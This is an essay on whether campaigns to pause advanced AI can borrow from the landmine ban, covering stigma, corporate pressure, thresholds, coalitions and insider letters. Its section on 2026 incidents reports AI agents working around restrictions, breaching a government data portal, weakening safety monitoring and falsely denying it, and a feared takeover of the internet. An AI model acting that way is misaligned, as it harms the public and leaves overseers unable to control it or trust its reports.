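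Campaigners can photograph a landmine and armies can destroy it, whereas an AI model is software whose most visible physical trace is the data center. Politicians such as Sanders have already tried to stop data center construction, but a data center looks the same from outside whether its chips are running an existing model to answer questions or training a stronger one.

The lack of civilian benefits may have mattered most. Nobody used anti-personnel mines at home or at work, so ordinary people could condemn them without giving anything up. According to the same press release, hundreds of millions of people already rely on advanced AI. Many of them tell pollsters they worry about it, but people can worry about a product and still use it every day.

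### Four targets

People who talk about stigmatizing AI may have different targets in mind, and the missing features matter more for some targets than for others.

| Target | What would help campaigners | What would get in their way |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a whole | Anger about jobs, fake images and chatbots would all count toward it. | It would condemn medical tools and everyday products along with dangerous research. |
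| Capability beyond a threshold | This is what pause groups actually want to stop. | The public cannot see the threshold, and the worst harms are still predictions. |
| The companies | They have names, offices, investors and customers. | Many customers like what they sell, and each company can say that a rival would take its place. |
| The people who work there | Few people have the necessary skills, and most care what their peers think. | Some of them work on safety or support a slowdown. |

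PauseAI wants to exempt narrow systems, so it has no reason to condemn AI as a whole. But people may not distinguish the AI it wants to pause from other AI. Landmine campaigners could leave anti-tank mines out of their treaty because those are different objects from anti-personnel mines. With AI, the same product may be both a chatbot that upsets parents and a model that could help build its own successor.

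Some campaigners have recently focused on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make AI more capable. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, responded to the September call by heads of state by asking for immediate limits on it. Self-improvement is easier to explain than a count of training operations, and the idea of a machine redesigning itself without supervision already frightens people. But it is a matter of degree, because programmers at AI companies use AI to write code, and campaigners would have to say how much of this is too much.

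### Miller's moral backlash

In 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that a moral backlash could slow AI more than even very strict regulation or a formal moratorium. He thought the backlash would start with narrow AI, as people lost their jobs, saw AI used for disturbing sexual content, or heard of criminals using it to kill. Their outrage would then spread to the whole field, because people tend to treat anything connected with an evil activity as tainted.

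Miller described four ways in which this would slow research:

- Talented people would leave. They could earn good money in computer games or cybersecurity without their families being ashamed of them.
- Investors would sell, first those with ethical rules and then those who feared a falling share price.
- Suppliers of chips, office space and legal services would refuse the companies' business.
- Governments would find it easier to pass laws, as they did after the public turned against chemical weapons and human cloning.

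He also thought stigma could help with enforcement. If most people believed that building artificial general intelligence was evil, colleagues and relatives would report anyone doing it, and governments would need less surveillance. This part of the argument is the most relevant to small secret projects, which worry even supporters of strict inspections.

Timing is a problem for pause groups. Miller was considering whether a backlash could delay AI before 2043, and he expected one over unemployment within roughly 5 to 20 years. If superintelligence is likely to come much sooner, the backlash would need to start early and spread fast. It would also have to reach every country with a capable developer, because a stigma that existed mainly in California would put little social pressure on a researcher in Beijing.

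Another reply is that weak stigma rarely stops a profitable industry, which Miller's own comparisons support. He pointed out that many investors already avoid tobacco, gambling, pornography and weapons. These industries remain large because other investors buy the shares and customers still want the products. Stigma may have made them smaller or easier to regulate, which would be useful for AI too. But a pause needs every leading developer to stop, and AI companies that lose their more scrupulous investors can still train models.

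Miller later took a harder line, calling for people to denounce those who lead, fund and work for companies building superintelligence, then welcome back anyone who left and exposed what they had seen. He complained that high pay led staff at these companies to ignore their ethical qualms. This weakens his earlier argument, because well-paid staff might ignore shame too. Miller could fairly answer that nobody has tested this, because most critics inside the AI safety community have been polite to people they regard as friends.

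### Criticism of people who join AI companies

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has been much less polite. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at a large grantmaking organization, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He explained at length why he was going even though he thought companies like Anthropic had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. Elmore called him a "sellout" and his explanation "grade A cope". In her view, someone who believes the danger is that great should not help the company that is creating it.

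Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in the reasons people give for breaking them. Few software engineers publish an essay to justify a new job, so Carlsmith's long explanation suggests a norm against joining AI companies, at least among people who worry about extinction. But the norm did not stop him, and it seems to be strongest in a small community that supplies many of the companies' safety researchers. If only the most worried candidates stayed away, the companies would keep building AI with staff who cared less about the danger.

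The other common reply is that personal attacks drive away allies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 researchers, engineers and executives from leading AI companies asked the US government to support a framework for slowing development if systems outgrew the available safety measures. According to *More than 1200 AI experts call for framework*, they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories asked for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Pause groups want much the same tools, and engineers whom activists call evil may be less willing to help those groups design them.

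There is a little direct evidence of this effect. When Miller made his later argument in an online discussion, an alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that the tactic would probably fail and that it made him less willing to talk to the people using it. He particularly objected to other participants' comparisons with Nazis. One person's annoyance does not show how thousands of others would respond, and people who decide against a job at an AI company seldom announce it.

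Landmine campaigners mostly tried to recruit insiders. Fifteen retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that anti-personnel mines were not essential. The letter was influential because of its signatories' careers. Elmore could reply that those officers had retired, whereas the signatories of the AI letter are still building the systems they worry about. That distinction is fair, but it is a better reason to ask the AI signatories to stop work than to treat them as enemies.

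Another participant in the discussion with Miller suggested telling researchers that their work is evil, but not that they themselves are evil. Miller rejected this because a decade of friendly dialogue had not slowed the companies. Still, condemning only the work makes it easier for researchers to leave, since they can do so without accepting that they were bad people.

### The campaign against mine manufacturers

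Human Rights Watch's pressure on American manufacturers was the closest thing to a test of corporate stigma in the landmine campaign. Its researchers searched government records and lawsuit papers, the latter including invoices for mine parts. They identified 47 companies, more than twice as many as the Defense Department had acknowledged.

Human Rights Watch wrote to all of them, warning that it would publish a list of companies and that the US Campaign to Ban Landmines would then try to stigmatize those on it and call on shareholders to act. Companies that renounced, before publication, any future part in making anti-personnel mines would be praised on a separate list.

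By April 1997, 17 companies had renounced the landmine business, 17 had refused in writing and 13 had not answered in writing. Motorola was the first to agree, and it sent its subsidiaries a 40-page guideline for keeping the promise. Several companies acted as soon as they understood that their parts had gone into landmines.

The promise cost them very little, because the business they were giving up had stopped for the moment. Human Rights Watch found no American company that earned a significant share of its income from mines. The last large contracts had ended in 1996, and the Pentagon had no plans to buy more anti-personnel mines through fiscal year 2004. Hogendoorn (1998) explains in *Fields of Nightmares* that American stockpiles were full.

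Most still refused. Raytheon said it did not generally renounce lines of business, though it had already sold the business that supplied mine parts. AAI Corporation said it had no intention of making mines, then asked Human Rights Watch to leave it off the list of companies that had renounced them. Vishay, which made standard electronic parts, said it often did not know who would use them or for what. Alliant Techsystems, which had won $336 million in contracts for anti-personnel and anti-tank mines between 1985 and 1995, argued that campaigners should stigmatize governments that broke international law and leave responsible companies alone.

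Public pressure on the holdouts achieved even less. Two more companies had renounced mines by the end of 1997, bringing the total to 19. According to *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*, Human Rights Watch wrote again to 27 holdouts in 2000, and only Quantic Industries, which had been sympathetic three years earlier, changed its position. So research and private letters produced 17 promises, and three years of public campaigning added three. By then, about 43% of the companies had renounced mines, but the largest contractor had not.

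This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants to shame AI companies into stopping. Hogendoorn estimates that the world market for conventional anti-personnel mines was worth between $50 million and $200 million a year before it declined in the early 1990s. One contract between Anthropic and the US Department of War was worth $200 million, without adjusting for inflation. More capable models are the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and giving them up would cost far more than Motorola's promise did.

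AI companies are easier to influence in one respect. Mines could contain the same cheap components as pagers and refrigerators, so a supplier could plausibly say it did not know where its parts ended up. Advanced AI chips are expensive, and their makers know who buys them in large numbers. A chip company therefore could not easily use Vishay's excuse, although it would have much more money at stake.

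### The AI incidents of 2026

AI companies have supplied some of the evidence that campaigners once had to search for in court papers. The Finnish president's September call mentioned AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities, and the companies' disclosures are more specific.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic judged the impact of the actions minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

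OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and Information Age reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

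These reports are good evidence that AI agents sometimes act against their developers' wishes, a possibility critics used to dismiss as science fiction. The developers admit what happened, whereas landmine companies often denied their involvement until Human Rights Watch sent them their own invoices.

The disclosures are much weaker as evidence of harm. Mines were killing or injuring tens of thousands of people a year in the 1990s, while the known effects of these incidents were small. Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. The cases show a loss of control without the injuries that made people hate mines. Campaigners could argue from human dignity instead, as Rosert and Sauer advise for autonomous weapons, because that argument doesn't depend on casualties. However, it isn't obvious that training a more capable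 model treats anyone as an object.

The incidents also tend to support demands for better safety practices, which fall well short of a pause. The leaders who signed the September call knew about such behavior and asked for independent testing and shared incident reports. A reader of Anthropic's report could reasonably conclude that the company should test its models offline, which is roughly what it decided to do.

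If campaigners use the disclosures to shame companies, the companies could disclose less, since they choose much of what to publish and when. Compulsory reporting, which CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect call for in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), would reduce this problem. The three groups also want independent auditors to set the scope of investigations and to be able to publish the results.

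### Banning something that does not exist yet

Opponents of a superintelligence ban can object that it is impossible to ban something that does not yet exist. Without an example to examine, negotiators would have to guess at a definition. A broad definition would cover useful products, but narrowing it to exclude them might also exclude the dangerous system.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a possible precedent. Governments agreed to it before any army had widely fielded the weapon, and they defined the weapon by its purpose. An AI treaty could similarly ban projects that aim to build superintelligence. Some companies state this aim openly, and Meta has a division called Superintelligence Labs.

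However, a definition based on purpose is easy to evade. As opposition to mines grew, the Pentagon began describing the Claymore, which it had previously counted as an anti-personnel mine, as a "command detonated" munition. The Claymore's manufacturer, Mohawk Electrical Systems, then told Human Rights Watch that it did not consider the weapon an anti-personnel mine. Meta could easily evade a similar definition by renaming its division.

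Thresholds are the other reply, because regulators can apply them without agreeing on what superintelligence is. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, proposes worldwide limits on the computing used to train any model, with a procedure for lowering them as training methods improve. The reductions would have to be steep. If the computing needed to reach a given level falls to a third every year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit that starts at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and is meant to hold capability steady would have to follow

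10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 3<sup>n</sup>

after *n* years. After three years it would be about 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, or one twenty-seventh of the original limit. A regulator could revise a number every year, but it's hard to imagine the public feeling moral disgust at a training run that would have been legal the previous spring.

Capability thresholds describe the danger more directly, and several companies have written them into their safety policies. OpenAI, for instance, says in its policy that it will halt further development of a model with critical cyberattack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. These thresholds are easier to explain than computing limits but harder to check, because testers often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained it. The organizations behind the September statement complain that companies set, measure and judge their own limits.

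The two kinds of threshold could work together. Campaigners could condemn a capability, such as escaping human control, while the law used computing power to decide which projects need inspection. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests another approach, regulating large AI developers as organizations instead of regulating particular models or uses. This would suit a campaign that stigmatizes companies, but it would not by itself establish which research a company should stop.

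### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, asks for something narrower than a pause. It calls on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviors of AI to prohibit under any circumstances. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

The organizers give examples of possible red lines without endorsing any of them. Governments could forbid giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or releasing systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction. They could also forbid systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorization, or that people could not shut down after losing control of them. The last two bans would restrict the development of some advanced AI, so they overlap with what pause groups want.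 Companies could still build more capable models that stayed within the red lines.

Crossing a red line is easier to stigmatize than general AI capability because campaigners can tie many red lines to prohibitions that people already accept. Most governments have renounced biological and chemical weapons, and the United States and China have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. A politician can oppose an AI system that helps terrorists make a virus without having a view on superintelligence.

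The Call also cites the Mine Ban Treaty, which PauseAI's list of precedents omits, as evidence that middle powers and civil society can produce binding agreements when the largest military powers refuse to join. This is a documented case of borrowing from the landmine campaign, although the Call cites the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties alongside it. PauseAI has signed the Call as an organization, so it evidently does not see red lines as competing with a pause.

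The Call condemns no one for working in AI, so it has attracted people whom a campaign like Miller's would shun. Pachocki signed, as did Anthropic's chief information security officer and Z.ai, a Chinese company that develops AI models. This breadth helps with governments, but it also lets a company's staff sign without changing what they do at work.

The organizers held six workshops in five countries in the first six months and spoke with diplomats from more than twenty countries. They say participants at every workshop raised the same six areas of risk, including loss of control and offensive cyberattacks. They hoped that by the end of 2026 the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or that a group of willing states would start them.

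When the Call launched, Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* called it unlikely that the United States and China would slow down to enact red lines. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement the Call asked for. In September, two of its organizers, CeSIA and The Future Society, were still asking governments to open negotiations on international thresholds.

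The nearest diplomatic result is November's Paris declaration, published in English as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which promises a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten AI companies signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but accepted no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and CeSIA said the declaration was too weak. Two weeks later, the head of the UN asked countries to put AI safeguards in place within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Even on that timetable, the safeguards would come most of a year after the Call's deadline.

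A narrower demand has therefore not produced a quick agreement. Fifteen months is a short time for any treaty, since the landmine campaign needed about five years. But the Call's deadline was based on the expectation that the technology would move faster than diplomacy, and it has.

### Signs that stigma is taking hold

Votes and petitions are poor measures of stigma because people can vote or sign without giving up much. The mine manufacturers' promises were weak evidence for the same reason. Better evidence would be somebody giving up money, talent or a useful product to avoid association with advanced AI.

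Growing stigma would probably appear first in recruitment. Companies training the most capable models would have to pay more than other technology companies to hire people with the same skills, and candidates who turned them down would give moral reasons. A fall in hiring alone would be weak evidence, because companies might be using AI to do more of the work. A better sign would be former employees leaving a company's name off their résumés.

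Investors could also show that general AI is stigmatized by excluding companies that train the most advanced models while still funding medical or other narrow AI. A fall in all AI shares would more likely mean that investors expected lower profits. Campaigners would also need to check whether exclusion raised the companies' cost of capital, since other investors may replace the ones who leave.

Procurement would be the clearest test, because governments are large customers and their rules are public. The Global Call suggests writing red lines into these rules. In the best-known case so far, a government opposed such limits. Early in 2026, according to the Global Call's website, Anthropic refused to drop the limits in its Department of War contract on using AI for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own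 companies to keep the same limits, but did not ask them to stop building more capable models. Some uses of AI have evidently become disreputable enough that a company will risk a large contract over them, with support from its competitors' staff.

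## Can a broad coalition form and hold together?

A treaty campaign usually needs organizations that will work together for years, and the landmine campaign kept more than a thousand of them behind one demand. Alliances on AI have brought together a wider range of people much faster, but have asked far less of them. For example, the Google and OpenAI employees who backed Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance did not have to join anything.

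### How weapons coalitions work

The landmine campaign's steering committee began with six organizations in October 1992, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (2019), a study of six disarmament campaigns. The organizations brought different skills. Human Rights Watch investigated the weapon and its makers, the Mines Advisory Group cleared mines, and Handicap International worked with people injured by mines. National campaigns lobbied their own governments, and survivors told officials what had happened to them.

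The killer robots campaign followed the same pattern. Seven NGOs met in New York in November 2012. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, recalls that the NGOs agreed on its goal, decided to form a steering committee, and only then invited other groups to endorse it. An organization that disliked the goal could stay away but could not easily change it, which helped keep the demand simple.

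The landmine campaign grew from its six founders to more than 1,200 members by 1999. The killer robots campaign started with a steering committee of eight in April 2013, and 29 organizations had joined by mid-May, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. It had 160 members in 2020 and now has more than 300. After more than thirteen years, it is about a quarter of the size the landmine campaign reached in seven.

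These totals overstate how much work members do. A large NGO usually takes part through a few specialists, while the rest of its staff work on other things. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom was on the killer robots campaign's steering committee, but when Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen searched its disarmament website in 2017, they found 228 mentions of "nuclear ban negotiations" and only 28 of "killer robots". Another committee member, Article 36, named explosive weapons and a nuclear ban as its main priorities that year. Wareham said that funding was falling and that the campaign was struggling to keep the people it needed.

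### Why gatekeepers adopt some causes

The political scientist Charli Carpenter has studied why only some weapons attract campaigns. In a 2012 post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, she wrote that the most important factor in a campaign's prominence is whether Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross take part. Other groups tend to follow once either one commits resources, and the issue usually remains marginal if both stay away.

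In Carpenter's account, a small group of academics had been warning about autonomous weapons since 2004, with almost no response from established NGOs. Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross at first dismissed the subject as too much like science fiction. Then the Red Cross's president discussed it in a 2011 speech, and in November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a full report calling for a ban. Carpenter thinks the way an organization takes up an issue matters. A long report takes staff time and money, so other groups can see that the organization is serious.

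Gatekeepers look for the direct harm and simple message that help any campaign, and for an issue that politicians are already discussing. They also have to frame it to fit their mandates. Human Rights Watch argues from human rights and humanitarian law, so its report focused on the danger to civilians and gave less attention to the fear that robots would make wars more likely. Public interest alone doesn't determine which issues they choose. Carpenter points out that remotely piloted drones worried far more people than autonomous weapons did, yet campaigners sought a ban on autonomous weapons.

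Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think Carpenter gives the gatekeepers too much credit. The Red Cross did not endorse a landmine ban until February 1994, more than a year after the campaign began, and had previously preferred mines that destroyed themselves after a war. At Human Rights Watch, a memo on autonomous weapons circulated for about a year without urgency, and serious work began only after Article 36, then a tiny new NGO, publicly called for a ban. On this view, large organizations often join because they fear that someone else will define the issue first.

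The record partly supports both accounts. Human Rights Watch helped found both campaigns, so neither shows what small groups could have achieved without it. But Article 36 evidently did not need permission to start. A small campaign might do better to make itself hard to ignore than spend years asking a famous organization to lead.

Individual careers also explain a good deal about when campaigns begin. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found that new campaigns tended to start when experienced campaigners finished an old one, whether or not the politics looked promising. Wareham helped Jody Williams coordinate the landmine campaign, worked on cluster munitions and small arms at Oxfam New Zealand, and later ran the killer robots campaign from Human Rights Watch. Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes worked together against cluster munitions before founding Article 36.

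Campaigners who move from one cause to another bring their methods with them. Doctors launched the nuclear abolition campaign, ICAN, in 2007 with traditional arguments about war and the unreliability of deterrence. Veterans of the cluster munitions campaign began to join around 2010, and ICAN shifted its focus to the suffering that nuclear explosions cause. It won its treaty in 2017, so reusing a method can work. But disarmament specialists at a 2018 Harvard meeting warned colleagues against applying the same tactics to every weapon.

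Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots do not appear to have taken a position on a general AI pause. All three have worked on autonomous weapons, which are subject to the laws of war, but those laws do not govern the training of commercial models. The main harm that pause groups fear also has no victims yet, and the specialists who might take up the issue are still busy with the talks on autonomous weapons.

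### Three alliances on AI

Advocates of restraint have built three broad alliances since October 2025, each around a written text. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 signatories, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). In March 2026 it announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which covers issues from child safety to monopolies. In August, PauseAI partnered with WeMove Europe, a campaigning organization with a community of more than 700,000 people, on *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to European Union institutions and governments.

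| Text | Demand on advanced AI | Support | Visible commitment of staff or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public clearly supports it | More than 134,000 people, by FLI's count | FLI organized the statement and paid for a poll. Signatories gave their names. |
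| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Much the same prohibition, as one of 33 principles | 908 people and 313 organizations | Some organizations sent people to drafting workshops. Later signatories only had to endorse the text. |
| WeMove petition | EU leadership toward a temporary pause on the most powerful AI | Members of the public | WeMove and PauseAI run the petition. Signatories give a name, email address and country. |

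The Statement on Superintelligence has the most surprising signatories. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Prince Harry, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and an adviser to the Pope. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

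Another signatory, Beatrice Fihn, led ICAN when it won the nuclear weapons treaty. Her signature links the signatories to humanitarian disarmament, but she signed as an individual, so it does not add the support of ICAN's staff or member organizations.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration looks more like a coalition because organizations helped write it. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin 2026) reports that they drafted it at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen. Reaching agreement among them took more time and travel than collecting signatures would have.

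FLI is also paying for an advertising campaign of up to $8 million, which began in five American states. Few pause groups could afford anything similar, and PauseAI has spent less than a tenth of that amount since 2023. But the money comes from one organization, and the declaration does not require the other 312 to contribute. It is unclear who would keep the alliance going if FLI changed its priorities. This was less of a problem for the landmine campaign because its members ran campaigns of their own.

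### Where the alliances could split

The three texts leave room for disagreements that a negotiation would expose. One is between people worried about AI's present effects and people worried about extinction. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, backed the "spirit" of the Pro-Human principles but added its own statement. It wants stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. It also stresses the technology's limitations and rejects the idea that adoption is inevitable.

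A union that opposes superintelligence would still have good reason to accept a law that protected jobs but did not restrict the training of new models. Such a law would not meet PauseAI's main demand. The alliance's 33 principles allow a government to satisfy some members and ignore the rest. The landmine campaign's single demand gave governments fewer chances to do that.

Members also come from opposite political camps. The Pro-Human list includes Bannon and the Institute for Family Studies as well as Ralph Nader and the Progressive Democrats of America. They can agree that children need protection from manipulative chatbots, but the unions' requests for collective bargaining and civil rights enforcement will appeal to fewer conservatives. In its petition, WeMove attacks "tech billionaires" and asks for AI to become a common good rather than a source of investor profit. That suits WeMove's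 supporters but makes it harder for PauseAI to stay nonpartisan.

Disarmament campaigners have had similar quarrels. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen describe how human rights, development and peace groups formed a network on small arms in 1998 but disagreed about how to present the problem. Human Rights Watch was wary of seeking a prohibition because of the American gun lobby. In 2003 Amnesty International and Oxfam started a separate coalition, without Human Rights Watch, to campaign for controls on the arms trade, and the UN adopted an Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. A split need not ruin a cause if the people who leave agree on a specific goal and have the staff to pursue it.

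The most serious disagreement for pause groups is about what the Statement on Superintelligence means. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said at its launch that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Moore wants companies to develop powerful AI tools rapidly. In its announcement, FLI distinguished the statement's demand from a general slowdown in AI development. Signing the statement is therefore poor evidence that someone supports PauseAI's proposed pause, which would apply to systems far short of superintelligence.

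Voters are divided in much the same way. In a poll that FLI released with the statement, 30% of American adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it once developers had shown it to be safe and controllable, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. If a company later persuaded most scientists that its system was safe, the combined majority of 64% could lose as many as all of the 34%. Groups that want a permanent ban, such as Stop AI, would then be campaigning against some of their former allies.

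WeMove's petition has a version of this problem, because it sets two different conditions for ending a pause. It first asks for a pause until companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe, and later for one until governments have drafted a global treaty. Governments could finish a draft while the systems remained dangerous, or evaluators could approve a system years before any treaty. A minister deciding when to lift a pause would have to consider this difference, though people signing the petition may not care about it.

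### The employees' letter

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which did something close to asking governments to help their companies slow down. Landmine manufacturers made no similar request. The signatories wrote that companies were close to automating AI research and that progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so society might need "the option to buy time".

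The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz argues that this wording allowed so many senior people to sign, because they could support developing the means to slow down without agreeing on when to use them.

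| Company | Signatories | Employees listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are small, although they cover only the first day and include people whose jobs have nothing to do with research. Half of the signatories in the table worked for Anthropic. Some signatories apparently felt exposed, since 267 of the 1,134 people then on the public list were anonymous, according to a copy made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). The seniority of others partly made up for these weaknesses. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's founders signed the letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

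Signatories wanted quite different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who signed said he was against stopping and would fight to keep a pause from lasting forever. Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants a ban, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but said it was still "softpedaling" the danger.

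### Amodei's alternative to a pause

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the employees' letter in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models now. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the OpenAI breach had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet.

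Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access as employees, so that the evaluators could check how a model was trained as well as how it behaved. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

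He distinguished pacing from a pause, writing that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Today's models are far more useful for that, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Pause groups would answer that the safest time to stop is before dangerous systems exist. A year or two would also be too little if the research takes decades, as Scher and colleagues expect it may.

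Other companies responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI also committed to admitting evaluators. But some technology leaders resented the suggestion that companies could not ensure safety by themselves, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated slowdown* (Huamani, 2026).

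In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which sets the company back in a way that signing a statement would not. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI would be large, and companies can build it safely.

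### Allies or replacements

Insiders have given the outside campaign credibility that it could not have produced alone. Opponents can dismiss a protester who says that companies are losing control of AI more easily than they can dismiss OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross have been silent on a pause, so senior AI researchers may be the nearest thing the campaign has to gatekeepers.

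WeMove used the signatories' authority within weeks of the July letter. In its petition, WeMove says that the people building AI have called on governments to slow the race and are "asking for a break". The signatories had jointly asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible. Some did want more, but a pause campaign that overstates what insiders have said gives them an easy reason to disown it.

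The milder demand is also spreading. In early September, before Amodei's essay, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called for coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier", in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Their appeal was addressed to the companies, used the employees' phrase and did not mention a treaty. Amodei reports that a White House accord on superintelligence has since advocated steps similar to his plan for evaluators. Politicians who want to respond to public fear now have an option that the industry will accept, so they may see less need to fight the industry for a stronger one.

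Amodei's call for everyone to slow down invites suspicion because an agreed pace could protect Anthropic's lead, even if he is sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race at the time and was preparing to sell shares to the public while promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

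Amodei's proposals go beyond self-regulation, though. He wants any federal law to let states go further in most areas, and he says that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports these passages. The Pro-Human declaration also rejects a liability shield for AI companies and calls for independent oversight. Its supporters could back those parts of a bill without accepting Amodei's view of a pause. Outside evaluators and methods for verifying a slowdown would also be useful under a pause.

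The landmine campaign suggests that a milder proposal need not replace a stronger one. The Red Cross at first favored technical fixes, but the campaign kept demanding a ban, and the Red Cross eventually agreed. But the Red Cross didn't sell mines, while AI companies would have to give up their main source of growth to support a pause. Pause groups therefore have good reason to work with insiders on inspections and liability without letting them decide what the groups demand. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Pause groups could press him to specify what evidence would convince him and to let someone outside the company judge it.
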